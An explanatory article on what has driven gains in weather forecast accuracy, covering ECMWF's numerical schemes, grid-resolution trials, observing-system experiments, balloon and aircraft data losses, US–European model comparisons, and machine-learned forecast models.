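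Each step also takes more computation. The model has to estimate repeatedly where the air came from. That place usually lies between grid points, so the model then interpolates each quantity from the surrounding points, 32 of them in ECMWF's version. If such a scheme lengthens the time step from 2 to 20 minutes, a ten-day forecast needs 720 steps instead of 7,200. If each step takes 1.6 times as much computation, the total falls by a factor of 10/1.6 = 6.25, rather than 10.

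ECMWF wanted to double its model's horizontal resolution and increase the number of layers from 19 to 31. Diamantakis (2026), in *The semi-Lagrangian semi-implicit time stepping scheme in the ECMWF model IFS*, reports that this required at least 12 times the available computing power, while ECMWF had funding for only four times as much. The new semi-Lagrangian scheme, together with a grid that had fewer points near the poles, made the upgrade possible by making the model about six times faster. When computers become ten times faster every five years, a sixfold speedup is equivalent to almost four years of hardware improvement.

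Even this factor of six did not come from the semi-Lagrangian scheme alone. The earlier article credits the scheme with all of it, but the 2026 lecture credits the scheme and the new grid together. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation CY25R1 Part III Dynamics and Numerical Procedures* puts the grid's advantage at about 25% and also lists savings in the spectral transforms.

The gain also depends on the resolution. With the older method, the longest stable time step shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. When ECMWF went from 25 to 16 km in 2010, the spacing shrank by a factor of 1.6, but the new scheme's time step shrank by a factor of only 1.2, from 12 to 10 minutes. Its advantage in the number of steps therefore grew by about a third. The scheme is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of computation, so the factor of six applies only to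 the resolution of the early 1990s.

A compute-equivalent gain also assumes that the method needing less computation works equally well. Repeated interpolation smooths out sharp contrasts, and Diamantakis links this to a persistent cold error near the top of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The scheme was still well worth adopting, and ECMWF used the computation it saved to run a finer grid. A study that compared forecast accuracy with grid spacing would therefore attribute to resolution an improvement that depended partly on a better algorithm.

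### Trials of a finer grid alone

A trial that refines the grid and leaves the rest of the system alone comes closest to a pure test of computing power. ECMWF's upgrade of January 2010 was fairly close to such a trial. *Increased resolution in the ECMWF deterministic and ensemble prediction systems* (Miller and colleagues, 2010) reports that the upgrade reduced the main model's grid spacing from 25 to 16 km and kept the same number of layers. This multiplied the number of grid points by 2.5 and the number of arithmetic operations for a ten-day forecast by 3.7.

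ECMWF compared 615 forecasts from each version. The finer grid improved the anomaly correlation of the 500 hPa height at all lead times up to eight days in the northern hemisphere, and up to five and a half days in the southern hemisphere and Europe. ECMWF also refined the grid of its ensemble from 50 to 32 km for the first ten days. In a trial on 88 dates, the ensemble forecasts gained up to eight hours.

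The upgrade still changed more than the forecast grid. ECMWF also refined the grids for 4D-Var and ocean waves, and corrected how sunlight interacts with clouds. More realistic mountains led the assimilation system to accept more observations near the ground, including 1.5% more balloon temperatures at 1000 hPa in the northern hemisphere. In another test, ECMWF used an even finer grid for the last stage of 4D-Var, but the extra computation did not bring the expected improvement. Researchers first had to fix problems with the error statistics at that resolution.

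Buizza's experiment better isolates the effect of grid spacing, because it ran one version of the model on six grids from the same analysis. Refining the grid from 210 to 50 km took about 50 times the computation. The error then reached a quarter of its limit after 4.4 days instead of 3.5, a gain of 0.9 days. The gain was only 0.4 days at half the limit, which the error reached at around seven days.

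Each tenfold increase in computation therefore gained about 0.5 days at the first threshold and 0.2 at the second. The historical trend implies a gain of half a day per tenfold increase, if forecasts gain one day per decade and computers become ten times faster every five years. Buizza's direct test supports that figure for forecasts about four days ahead, but shows only about half that gain for forecasts a week ahead.

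The returns also diminished. Going from 210 to 125 km gained 0.4 days and took less than three times the computation, while going from 125 to 50 km gained 0.5 days and took about 20 times.

Buizza compares this second refinement with the progress that Simmons and Hollingsworth reported. ECMWF's forecasts gained about one day over the 1990s, while it refined its grid by a similar factor and also improved the model and data assimilation. By this comparison, the finer grid alone would account for about half of the gain in short forecasts. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different scores and because ECMWF started the decade with a grid already finer than 125 km, where further refinement helps less.

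The experiment also leaves out any gain from finer grids improving the starting conditions, which would raise the estimate, because all its forecasts started from the same analysis. An earlier ECMWF upgrade refined the ensemble's grid from 125 to 80 km and also refined the analysis grid, and forecasts about five days ahead gained around half a day. In Buizza's experiment, refining only the forecast grid by the same amount gained 0.3 days. Better starting conditions may explain the difference, although the two figures come from different model versions and slightly different lead times.

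## Forecasts made with some observations withheld

An observing-system experiment changes the observations and keeps the forecast system the same, the reverse of an upgrade trial. Meteorologists leave out one type of observation, rerun data assimilation and the forecasts for several months, and measure how much accuracy the forecasts lose. A second method, forecast sensitivity to observation impact, keeps all the observations and calculates how much each one reduced the forecast error. The two methods can give very different figures for the same instrument, because other observations often make up for a missing one.

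### Leaving out one type of observation

ECMWF published a large set of these experiments in 2026, in *A comparison of observing system experiments*. They cover the summer of 2022 and the following winter. A control run used all the observations, and four other runs each left out one group:

- conventional observations, meaning balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and surface stations
- microwave radiation measured by satellites
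- infrared radiation measured by satellites
- radio occultation, which infers temperature from how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites.

Each short forecast carries information from earlier observations into the next analysis, so the influence of a withheld type of observation takes time to fade. ECMWF therefore left the first four days of the experiments out of the scores. It compared all the forecasts with its operational analysis, which had used the full set of observations, and concentrated on lead times of two days or more because the forecast and the analysis may share errors at shorter lead times.

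In the northern hemisphere, withholding conventional observations worsened forecasts the most. In the southern hemisphere, which has far fewer of these observations, withholding microwave measurements had the largest effect. Withholding infrared or radio occultation measurements had a smaller but statistically clear effect on forecasts of the 500 hPa height, especially in the south. The results for the physics-based model closely resemble those in *Global observing system experiments in the ECMWF assimilation system*, which reported similar experiments in 2019. The main change is that radio occultation now matters more, probably because ECMWF assimilates many more of these measurements.

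ECMWF started both its physics-based model and its machine-learned model from each analysis. For the machine-learned model, the largest loss in each hemisphere was about six hours of forecast range at day five. The physics-based model tended to lose less. At a gain of one day of range per decade, six hours is about two and a half years of progress, which seems a small loss from withholding the world's entire network of balloons, aircraft, ships and surface stations.

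The loss is small because the remaining observations cover much of the same air. Even if the loss were six hours for each of the four groups, the total would be only one day. Without any observations, the simulated weather would drift from the real weather until the forecasts had no skill. The gains from successive upgrades add up to the total improvement, but the losses from removing one type of observation at a time can add up to far less than the loss from removing them all together.

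These experiments can also measure the effect of a real cut in observations. In January 2015, Russia reduced its balloon launches from two a day to one because of budget constraints. It had 111 of the world's roughly 800 balloon stations, more than any other country. *Global radiosonde network under pressure* (Ingleby, Rodwell and Isaksen, 2016) describes how ECMWF withheld the corresponding launches from forecasts for the previous winter and spring. In winter, the error of two-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height over Russia rose by 4 to 10%. The loss of accuracy then spread east across the Pacific and eventually around the northern hemisphere, where it was equivalent to about half a year of normal progress, or a little over an hour of forecast range.

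The balloons matter so much there because few aircraft take off or land in the region, and snow makes satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere hard to use. ECMWF presented its results to the Russian weather service, which resumed the second daily launch in April 2015.

### Dividing the credit among observations

An observing-system experiment takes months of reruns for each type of observation, while the second method gives a figure for every individual observation at once. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) cites Langland and Baker's 2004 work as an origin of the measure.

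The method compares two forecasts for the same time, usually about a day ahead. One starts from the new analysis. The other starts from the earlier short forecast, before the new observations corrected it. Let fₐ and f_b be these two forecasts, and t the state that the atmosphere turned out to have. For a single quantity, the difference between their squared errors is

(fₐ − t)² − (f_b − t)² = (fₐ − f_b) × [(fₐ − t) + (f_b − t)]

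The two forecasts differ only because of the new observations. Let d be the list of differences between the observations and the short forecast, K the weights that data assimilation gives them, and M a linearized forecast model, in which small changes to the starting conditions cause proportional changes to the forecast. Then fₐ − f_b is approximately MKd, and

impact of observation i ≈ dᵢ × {KᵀMᵀ[(fₐ − t) + (f_b − t)]}ᵢ

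Here Mᵀ is the adjoint, the linearized model run backward. It calculates how sensitive the errors at the end of the forecast are to each value in the starting conditions. Kᵀ then converts this into a sensitivity to each observation. A negative impact means the observation reduced the error. Centers combine errors in wind, temperature and pressure into a single weighted total. They use the method only for short forecasts because the linear approximation fails as differences grow.

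Some observations make the forecast worse. *On methods for assessment of the value of observations* (Hu, 2025) attributes this to random measurement errors and imperfections in data assimilation. For example, a thermometer that happens to read too high can make a good short forecast less accurate. Centers therefore average the impacts over many observations.

Suppose we put a second, equally good thermometer next to the one in the earlier example. The short forecast has an error variance of 4 and each thermometer an error variance of 1, so the analysis has an error variance of 1 / (1/4 + 1 + 1) = 0.44. Together the thermometers remove 3.56 of the original 4, and the adjoint method credits each with half of that, or 1.78. But if one thermometer breaks, the analysis error variance rises only to 0.8, an increase of 0.36, which is one fifth of the reduction credited to that thermometer.

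A weather service deciding whether to repair the broken thermometer needs to know the loss. The credit is more useful for checking whether each instrument is working well within the present network. In practice, the gap between credit and loss also depends on time, because an observing-system experiment leaves an instrument out of every assimilation cycle, so the short forecasts gradually get worse too. The adjoint method covers one cycle at a time and starts from a short forecast that has already benefited from the instrument's earlier measurements.

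According to the Met Office (2025), satellites supply 90 to 95% of the observations it assimilates for its global forecasts, but conventional observations account for about 20% of the adjoint-based impact. If satellites account for the rest, the average conventional observation contributes roughly two to five times as much as the average satellite observation. Dahoui puts the conventional share of impact at ECMWF at around 30%. The table compares the adjoint-based results with those of the 2026 experiments.

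| Observations | Loss when ECMWF withheld them | Adjoint-based impact |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Largest in the northern hemisphere | About 30% at ECMWF, 20% at the Met Office |
| Microwave | Largest in the southern hemisphere | With infrared, the largest at ECMWF |
| Infrared | Smaller, clearest in the southern hemisphere | With microwave, the largest at ECMWF |
| Radio occultation | Smaller in the lower atmosphere, strong in the tropical stratosphere | Next after microwave and infrared |

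The two columns differ partly because they cover different regions and lead times. Conventional observations also have an indirect effect, because centers use balloon measurements, among others, to estimate and correct systematic errors in many satellite instruments. If an adjoint calculation treats these corrections as fixed, it counts accuracy that partly depends on the balloons as the satellites' contribution. When ECMWF withheld all conventional observations, the average sea-level pressure in its analyses fell by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes, and the average temperature of the lower tropical atmosphere fell by more than 0.4 °C in places. Withholding satellite measurements changed these averages much less.

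Neither column shows how much observations contributed to the improvement in forecasts since 1980. The adjoint method divides up the error reduction from new observations in each assimilation cycle, so its shares add up to 100% no matter how much the forecast model has improved. An observing-system experiment measures how much a type of observation improves forecasts now, but some types, such as weather balloons, were already in use in 1980. To estimate how much observations contributed to the improvement, we would have to withhold only what the observing network has gained since then.

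### How the value of observations depends on the forecast system

Better data assimilation can make the same observations more useful, and the southern hemisphere is the main historical example. In the early 1980s, three-day forecasts for the southern hemisphere were only a little better than five-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere, and southern five-day forecasts were only a little better than northern seven-day ones. Simmons and Hollingsworth show that by 2001, southern forecasts were almost as good as northern forecasts at the same lead time.

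Accounts differ on what caused this catch-up. The Met Office emphasizes satellites, while Dahoui names both 4D-Var and the direct use of radiation measured by satellites. ECMWF made both changes within two years. The radiation measurements came from older satellite instruments and a new generation called ATOVS, and ECMWF also added measurements of wind over the sea from other satellites.

Using the radiation measurements directly matters because many different temperature profiles can produce nearly the same radiation at the satellite. Centers previously assimilated temperature profiles that specialists had derived from the radiation by filling in the missing detail with assumptions. Errors in those assumptions then entered the analysis as if they were measurements. With direct use, the assimilation system fills in the detail from its own short forecast, which it weights according to the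 forecast's estimated error.

Forecasts could improve greatly without 4D-Var. The Met Office and NCEP also made large gains in the southern hemisphere around 2000, and both reported benefits from using radiation measurements directly and from three-dimensional variational assimilation, a simpler method that does not follow the weather through a time window. But both centers were receiving data from the new satellites too, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the instruments and how much from the method.

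The reruns of old weather come closer, because they apply a newer system to satellite data from the early 1980s. ERA-40 did much better in the Southern Hemisphere in those years than NCEP's older reanalysis system, which suggests that much of the information was already in the early satellite data.

Simmons and Hollingsworth also cite two sets of observing-system experiments at ECMWF. Bouttier and Kelly found in 2001 that satellite data improved northern hemisphere forecasts more than Kelly had reported in 1997. Simmons and Hollingsworth treat this as evidence that ECMWF had learned to use satellite data better. That is plausible, since Bouttier and Kelly used 4D-Var and Kelly's results probably came from an earlier system. But the ATOVS satellite instruments had also arrived between the two studies, so the larger benefit could have come from the new instruments, better use of the data, or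 both.

A cleaner comparison would run both systems on the same dates, each with and without the same older satellites. Any difference in the satellites' benefit would then come from the systems. That difference can be large, as in the earlier example, where correcting the weight given to the thermometer more than doubled its benefit although the instrument was the same.

The value of observations can also depend on the forecast model. In ECMWF's 2026 experiments, both models started from identical analyses, but the machine-learned model usually lost more accuracy when observations were missing. The difference was largest in the tropics. For winds at the 200 hPa level, about 12 km up, withholding conventional, microwave or infrared observations raised the machine-learned model's five-day error by at least twice the percentage by which it raised the other model's.

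ECMWF gives two possible reasons. One is that the machine-learned model adds less error of its own, so errors in the starting conditions make up a larger part of the total. This would agree with the equations of error growth, in which better starting conditions help more when the model is better. The other is that the model learned from analyses made with a full set of observations, and it may do badly when the starting conditions differ from those it learned from.

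The difference between the seasons gives some support to the first reason. The machine-learned model lost more from June to August, when its advantage over the physics-based model was also about twice as large as in the other season. Unfamiliar starting conditions alone do not explain this difference, because the starting conditions looked unfamiliar in both seasons. ECMWF still thinks the second reason may be more important, particularly for conventional observations, whose removal changed the average analysis most. It suggests training the model further on analyses made without the withheld observations. If most of the extra loss then disappeared, unfamiliar starting conditions would be the likely cause.

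### The loss of aircraft reports in 2020

Airliners measure temperature and wind, and weather services receive these measurements within minutes or hours. When the COVID-19 pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, aircraft reports fell by about 75% between mid-March and mid-April 2020. They recovered to almost half their normal level by July, according to Ingleby (2021), in *Science and technology seminar*.

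Researchers disagreed about the effect on forecasts. Chen scored global forecasts one to eight days ahead and reported large effects over remote regions such as Greenland, Siberia and Antarctica, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *COVID‐19 Pandemic Imperils Weather Forecast* (2020). *The impact of COVID-19 on weather forecasts* (Ingleby, Candy and colleagues, 2021) found no obvious loss of accuracy in 2020. Its experiments without aircraft data showed that these data help most at altitudes of 10 to 12 km and in short-range forecasts.

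These findings are partly compatible, since a loss at one altitude or in one region can be too small to see in a global score. But scores for 2020 are not enough to determine how much the missing reports reduced accuracy, because forecast skill varies from year to year with the weather, and there are no forecasts for the same months with normal air traffic.

In another talk, Ingleby (2021) lists further reasons why the reduction in aircraft data had no clear effect on the three-day scores of eight forecasting centers. More than a quarter of the data remained. Centers had also upgraded their systems and gained new satellite data, including winds from the Aeolus satellite and additional radio occultation measurements. Steady scores could therefore mean that the aircraft reports mattered little, or that other improvements offset a real loss of accuracy.

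Experiments with a US forecast system also suggest that the remaining reports were especially valuable. Inside Science's *When COVID-19 Emptied the Skies This Spring* describes two runs, one that withheld all aircraft reports and one that withheld 80% of them. Withholding 80% caused less than 80% of the loss in accuracy that withholding all of them did. James, one of the researchers, thinks a core group of reports provides most of the benefit. Removing the last tenth could reduce accuracy much more than removing the first tenth, which might make almost no difference.

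Simple averaging has the same effect even if all the instruments are equally good. Suppose a short forecast has an error variance of 4 and is combined with readings from five thermometers at one place, each with an error variance of 1. The resulting analysis has an error variance of 0.19. Removing four thermometers raises it to 0.8, and removing the fifth raises it to 4. Removing the first 80% of the instruments therefore causes only 16% of the total increase in error variance. The effect should be weaker for real aircraft, because they do not all measure the same air.

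### Fewer US balloon launches in 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025, the US National Weather Service cut weather balloon launches at six stations from two a day to one because it lacked staff (*Reduction of Radiosonde Observations (RAOB) to One Flight Per Day*, 2025). It had already suspended all launches at Omaha, Rapid City and Kotzebue, Alaska (CBS News, *National Weather Service scaling back balloon launches due to cuts*). By June, Mass counted reductions at about ten of 92 stations and put the drop in launches at about 10% (*Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations Mean Reduced Forecast Skill?*, 2025). ECMWF saw a similar drop in the balloon observations it received (Water Education Foundation, *Donald Trump cuts will impact weather forecasts across world, agency warns*).

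The number of missing observations is well documented, but their effect on forecasts is not. In March 2025, experts quoted in ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches* predicted a decline. Mass expected very little effect, because balloons now supply a much smaller share of the data, and he found no decline in the scores. ECMWF's director general, Florian Pappenberger, said in January 2026 that the center had seen "no operational impact" so far from the announced US cuts (reported by SpaceDaily). There could still be a small loss, because the scores also depend on the weather and on other changes to the forecast systems.

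The Russian experiment gives a rough idea of how much the US cuts matter. Russia stopped about 111 launches a day, which set northern hemisphere forecasts back by half a year of progress. The US cuts, at a tenth of the launches from 92 stations, come to about 18 a day. If the damage were proportional, they would have set forecasts for the hemisphere back by about one month. The effect per launch is probably smaller over the contiguous United States, which has many more aircraft reports, but could be larger in Alaska. A change this small would be almost impossible to detect in a year's scores.

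By July 2026, more than 25 stations were routinely delaying their morning balloon launch until around midday, according to ARLnow's *Morning Poll*. Data from a late launch can still be used in later forecasts, but arrive too late for those that start in the morning. Meteorologists and an emergency manager said that missing balloon data had probably contributed to a poor forecast of tornadoes near Kansas City that April. The National Weather Service said it had seen "no evidence of degradation" in its models. Scores for the whole hemisphere would be little help in judging that day's forecast. To test whether the missing data made it worse, researchers could withhold data from similar launches before other tornado outbreaks and rerun a regional model. They can't rerun the Kansas City forecast with the missing measurements, because nobody made them.

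ARLnow also cites a NASA analysis in which balloons reduced the error of one-day northern hemisphere forecasts more than any single satellite instrument or the aircraft data did. This is good evidence that balloons are valuable, but it does not show how much accuracy the US lost. As with the two thermometers, an observation can account for a large share of the reduction in error even when the rest of the network would make up for most of its absence.

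Normal morning balloon launches resumed across the contiguous United States on 1 November 2026. Gerard (2026), in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*, says the evidence is mixed on how the earlier gaps affected forecast models, and thinks the effect probably varied between models. No one appears to have published an observing-system experiment on these cuts. Now that the full set of launches is available again, forecasting centers could run one, as ECMWF did for Russia, by comparing forecasts made with and without the launches that were missing in October.

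## Starting conditions exchanged between American and European models

Forecasting centers have access to largely the same observations, but some produce better forecasts than others. The best-known gap is between ECMWF and the US National Weather Service, whose main global forecasts come from the Global Forecast System (GFS). ECMWF's forecasts have usually been more accurate, and meteorologists have long disagreed about why. One way to investigate is to run the same forecast model from each center's analysis and compare the results.

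### The dispute over the American forecasts

Mass (2012), in *The U.S. Has Fallen Behind in Numerical Weather Prediction*, estimated ECMWF's lead at about one day, because its eight-day forecasts were roughly as good as the American seven-day ones. He blamed several causes. The US had too little computing power for a grid as fine as ECMWF's. It still used three-dimensional variational assimilation, while ECMWF, Britain and Canada used 4D-Var. Its modeling center had little contact with university researchers, and the head of the weather service had no authority over the government laboratories doing research on its behalf. Mass considered poor leadership the main problem, because the agency's leaders had tolerated all the others.

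Others have emphasized one cause. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told National Geographic (2013) that the gap was "a matter of resources". Massimo Bonavita, who works on data assimilation at ECMWF, told Gizmodo that the center's 12-hour observation window makes better use of satellite data. The US refined its grid in January 2015 and still trailed. Popular Science, citing *The New York Times*, then reported that more computing power would not be enough, because the American model also had problems representing basic physics. Scientific American's *Are Europeans Better Than Americans at Forecasting Storms?* lists data assimilation, computing power and physics together. It also quotes the meteorologist Jeff Masters as saying that the two models had forecast hurricane tracks about equally well over the previous three years.

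A commenter on Mass's article, writing as a modeler at the US center, gave another explanation. The center had to issue forecasts four times a day at fixed times, while ECMWF ran twice a day and could wait for more observations. Another reader replied that the British, Japanese and French services had similar deadlines and still did very well. Mass's charts also weaken the case for 4D-Var as the whole explanation, since Canada used it and was roughly level with the US.

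These explanations are hard to test separately because a center with more money can afford both the computers that 4D-Var needs and the scientists to develop it.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

ECMWF still leads, and Haiden and colleagues put its physics-based model about a third of a day ahead of other centers' models for large-scale weather. That figure describes other centers in general and comes from a different comparison than the 2012 figure, so it doesn't show that the American gap has shrunk by two-thirds since then. ECMWF's lead is less consistent for weather near the ground. Germany's weather service forecasts temperature better a day or two ahead, and several centers do better at short-range probability forecasts of rain.

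The evidence for 2026 is weaker. *AIFS ENS and ECM ENS Remain Top North America Medium-range Forecast Models*, from the private consultancy Climate Impact Company, ranks the GFS among the least accurate models for North American temperatures six to ten days ahead in the winter of 2025–26. But its scores cover only the latest 7 and 30 days, and ECMWF's single forecast also ranked near the bottom for forecasts 11 to 15 days ahead.

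Some of what Mass described has changed. American companies then paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for ECMWF's detailed forecasts, but ECMWF made all its real-time data free in 2025. NOAA is moving the computing for the GFS to Google Cloud and expects to finish in 2027, according to *NOAA Migrates Weather Supercomputing System to Google Cloud* (Smith, 2026).

### One model, two analyses

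*Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (Magnusson, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the main exchange experiment. ECMWF carried it out with a NOAA laboratory in Princeton, which had developed a third model, fvGFS. This model uses a different method from the GFS to calculate the movement of air, but most of the same formulas for small-scale processes. The researchers adapted fvGFS to start from either center's analysis and compared its forecasts with those of the two centers.

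| Configuration | Forecast model | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's forecast | ECMWF's model, 9 km grid | European |
| fvGFS, European start | fvGFS, 13 km grid | European |
| fvGFS, American start | fvGFS, 13 km grid | American |
| GFS forecast | GFS, 13 km grid | American |

The researchers used a forecast from every fifth day between 15 August 2015 and 9 August 2016, about 73 in all. The spacing made successive forecasts less likely to share the same errors. They scored all four configurations against the British Met Office's analysis to avoid favoring either center.

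The next table shows what each comparison tests and gives the results for the root-mean-square error of 500 hPa height forecasts five to seven days ahead.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF and fvGFS, European start | Forecast model | No significant difference |
| fvGFS, European and American starts | Starting conditions | European start clearly better in both hemispheres |
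| fvGFS, American start, and GFS | Forecast model, with much of the physics shared | fvGFS better in the northern hemisphere, little difference in the southern |
| ECMWF and GFS | Both | ECMWF clearly better |

The first three comparisons form a path from ECMWF's forecast to the American one, so their differences add up to the whole gap:

GFS error − ECMWF error = (GFS − fvGFS American) + (fvGFS American − fvGFS European) + (fvGFS European − ECMWF)

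At five to seven days, the last term is close to zero and the middle one is the largest. Magnusson and colleagues concluded that starting conditions mattered most to differences in this error for at least eight days, and to differences in rainfall error for five. However, the experiment did not include the GFS with European starting conditions or ECMWF's model with American ones. As with the missing combination in the reruns of old weather, the effect of better starting conditions could be larger or smaller in those models.

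ECMWF's own forecast was still the most accurate for the first two or three days, even compared with fvGFS started from the same analysis. Its model may have been better at short range, but Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the British analysis may simply resemble ECMWF's typical weather more closely. Starting a model from another model's analysis can also cause a sudden adjustment, and fvGFS started from the European analysis produced the most excess rain of the four in the first six hours.

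These results count against the claim that the American model's physics was the main reason for the gap, at least for large-scale weather. A model with most of that physics matched ECMWF when it used ECMWF's starting conditions. But the physics could still have harmed American forecasts indirectly, by making the American starting conditions less accurate.

### Average bias

The forecast model had more influence on the average error, or bias. In the northern hemisphere, fvGFS drifted toward heights that were too low with either set of starting conditions, while ECMWF's model drifted slightly upward and the GFS drifted slowly downward.

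Two models can have different biases and nearly the same root-mean-square error because the bias is a small part of the total:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the error

The biases here were no more than about 7 m. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 50 m, a bias of 6 m raises the root-mean-square error only to √(50² + 6²) = 50.4 m. Larger regional biases can also cancel out in an average over a hemisphere. Users who care about local temperature, cloud or wind may therefore notice differences between models that barely affect the 500 hPa score. Magnusson and colleagues expect the model to matter much more for those quantities.

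### Good days and bad days

The European analysis was better on average, but not every day. ECMWF's worst six-day forecast for Europe in the experiment started on 7 March 2016. It failed to predict an area of persistent high pressure over Scandinavia, and the GFS did far better. fvGFS made much the same mistake when it started from the European analysis, but a much smaller one when it started from the American analysis. By the second day, the two forecasts that started from the European analysis already had similar errors over the Atlantic, which is strong evidence that the starting conditions caused most of the failure.

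To see whether this was typical, the researchers calculated each configuration's error on every date and correlated the errors for each pair of configurations. A high correlation means two configurations tend to do badly on the same days. All pairs were correlated to some extent, since some weather is hard for any model to predict. Over Europe and the southeastern Pacific, the correlation was highest between configurations with the same starting conditions. The two fvGFS forecasts, which shared only the model, were about as weakly correlated as forecasts that shared neither the model nor the starting conditions.

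Over the contiguous United States, however, the errors of fvGFS with European starting conditions correlated more closely with those of fvGFS with American starting conditions than with ECMWF's for the first three days. After that, the two correlations were similar. The model therefore had more influence there on which days had bad forecasts, although the average error still depended mainly on the starting conditions.

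Magnusson and colleagues traced part of this to the Rocky Mountains. They examined the seven dates on which ECMWF's model and fvGFS, given the same starting conditions, diverged fastest over the central US. On average, a trough of low pressure was crossing the mountains on those dates. The two models also use different formulas for the drag that mountains exert on the wind. In ECMWF's model, most of the drag comes from small-scale turbulence, while in fvGFS most comes from waves that form as air flows over the mountains and from air that the mountains block. This difference is a plausible cause, but testing it would require rerunning the forecasts with the drag formulas exchanged.

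### Seven models, one analysis

A later project repeated the exchange with more models, because a result from just one could be a coincidence. Magnusson, Ackerley and colleagues (2022), in *Skill of Medium-Range Forecast Models Using the Same Initial Conditions*, started seven models from ECMWF's analyses on 122 dates between June 2018 and June 2019. The models came from ECMWF, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and the Princeton laboratory, which supplied a newer version of fvGFS.

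All seven models had similar errors for temperature at 500 hPa in the northern hemisphere. The British and Japanese models were also run from their own centers' analyses, and the Princeton model from the American one. These three runs had clearly larger errors than any model that started from ECMWF's analysis. The gap for the Princeton model was even wider in the southern hemisphere.

ECMWF's model still had the lowest error for most quantities and regions, but had an advantage because the starting analysis came from an earlier version of the same model. The other models had to adjust to another model's analysis, and some started without cloud water. Canada's model produced far too little rain at first, and the models generally took about three days to settle. The better scores with the European analysis suggest that this adjustment did little harm to the large-scale forecast.

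The models made different forecasts even though their average errors were similar. The closest pair in the northern hemisphere, ECMWF's model and the German one, still differed far more from each other than two successive versions of ECMWF's model did.

Extra computing power may have been more useful for producing the analysis than for running the forecast model. In the project, Japan's model ran on a 20 km grid and ECMWF's on a 9 km grid, so ECMWF's needed about 11 times as much computation by the factor-of-eight rule. Yet the two models had fairly similar errors at this level when they started from the same analysis. Computing power may still have mattered through that analysis, which came from a system with a 9 km grid, 4D-Var and 25 additional assimilation runs to estimate errors.

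### The model's part in the analysis

The main caveat in both studies is that the forecast model helps produce the analysis. ECMWF uses its own model for both the earlier short forecast and the runs through the 4D-Var window, so fvGFS benefits from that model whenever it starts from ECMWF's analysis.

The thermometer example shows how this can mislead. Suppose two centers have the same thermometer, with an error variance of 1, and use the same assimilation method. Short forecasts from the first center's model have an error variance of 4, and those from the second's have a variance of 1. Their analyses then have error variances of 0.8 and 0.5. If a third model is run from each analysis, it does better with the second center's, and we would credit the starting conditions even though the centers differ only in their forecast models.

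The credit given to "starting conditions" in these studies therefore covers the choice of observations, how long the center waits for them, the assimilation method, the forecast model and the computing power behind all of these. Exchanging finished analyses cannot separate these factors, so it leaves much of the dispute between Mass, McNoldy and Bonavita open. It does show that most of the American disadvantage was present before the forecast began. Machine-learned models that start from ECMWF's analyses also benefit from the physics-based model used to produce them.

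A fuller test would put the American model inside ECMWF's data assimilation system, run it for several months with the same observations, and start forecasts from the resulting analyses. If those forecasts were nearly as good as ECMWF's own, the assimilation method would account for most of ECMWF's advantage. This test would be much harder than exchanging finished analyses, because 4D-Var also needs a linearized version of the American model.

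### Why a gap differs from progress over time

The cause of a gap between two centers can differ from the cause of the improvement at either one. Suppose two centers start with equally good forecasts. Over 20 years, the first gains one day of lead time from a better model and one day from better starting conditions. The second gains one day from its model but only half a day from its starting conditions. The first center is now half a day ahead, entirely because of its starting conditions, even though better models produced half of its improvement and two-thirds of the second center's.

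The exchange experiments are therefore consistent with Magnusson and Källén's finding that the model and the starting conditions contributed similar amounts to ECMWF's progress. Models may have improved greatly at every center, partly because scientists share their methods, and so contribute little to the remaining gap between centers.

A new satellite that improves two centers' forecasts equally also doesn't change the difference between them, however much it adds to progress. Forecasts around Australia and New Zealand gained about two days from the observations of 1979, and a comparison between centers that benefited equally would not have shown any of that gain.

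To study progress with this method, researchers would have to exchange starting conditions between old and new systems instead of between countries. For the same dates, they could start ECMWF's current model from ERA-Interim's analyses, and ERA-Interim's 2006 model from current analyses. The results would show how much of the improvement depends on the model that runs the forecast. The rest of the improvement would include the newer model's contribution to the newer analysis.

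## Machine-learned weather models and what they inherit

Since 2022, several groups have replaced the physics-based forecast model with a neural network trained on past weather. Most of these networks still start from a conventional analysis, so comparing them with a physics-based model comes close to an exchange experiment in which only the forecast model changes. The networks are usually more accurate and need far less computation for each forecast. This apparently very large gain can't be credited to the new algorithm alone, because the networks learned from a reanalysis, which combines decades of observations with the physics of an older model and took a great deal of computation to produce.

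### How a learned model makes a forecast

A neural network is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design for weather. The input is the state of the atmosphere at one moment, with 71 quantities at each point of a 721 by 1,440 grid, or about 74 million numbers. The output is a prediction of the state six hours later. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average squared difference between the output and the ERA5 reanalysis for that time. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, with each output used as the next input.

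Errors build up when the network works from its own output, so developers usually add a second stage of training on longer forecasts. ECMWF first trains its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), on six-hour forecasts and then on forecasts of up to 72 hours.

Training a network to minimize squared error makes it blur uncertain detail, because squared error favors smooth forecasts. Newer systems avoid much of this blurring because they produce an ensemble of forecasts and are trained with a score for probability forecasts.

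The reanalysis is not available in time for a real forecast, so the network starts from the center's latest analysis. According to ECMWF, the current AIFS ensemble starts from the analysis made for the center's physics-based model and is not trained directly on observations.

### From research models to daily use

The first competitive models date from 2022 and 2023. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for comparing them, lists an early model by Ryan Keisler that took 5.5 days to train on one graphics processor and produced a forecast in about a second. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which uses a finer grid, took 16 days to train on 192 processors. Google followed with GraphCast in 2023 and the ensemble model GenCast in 2024.

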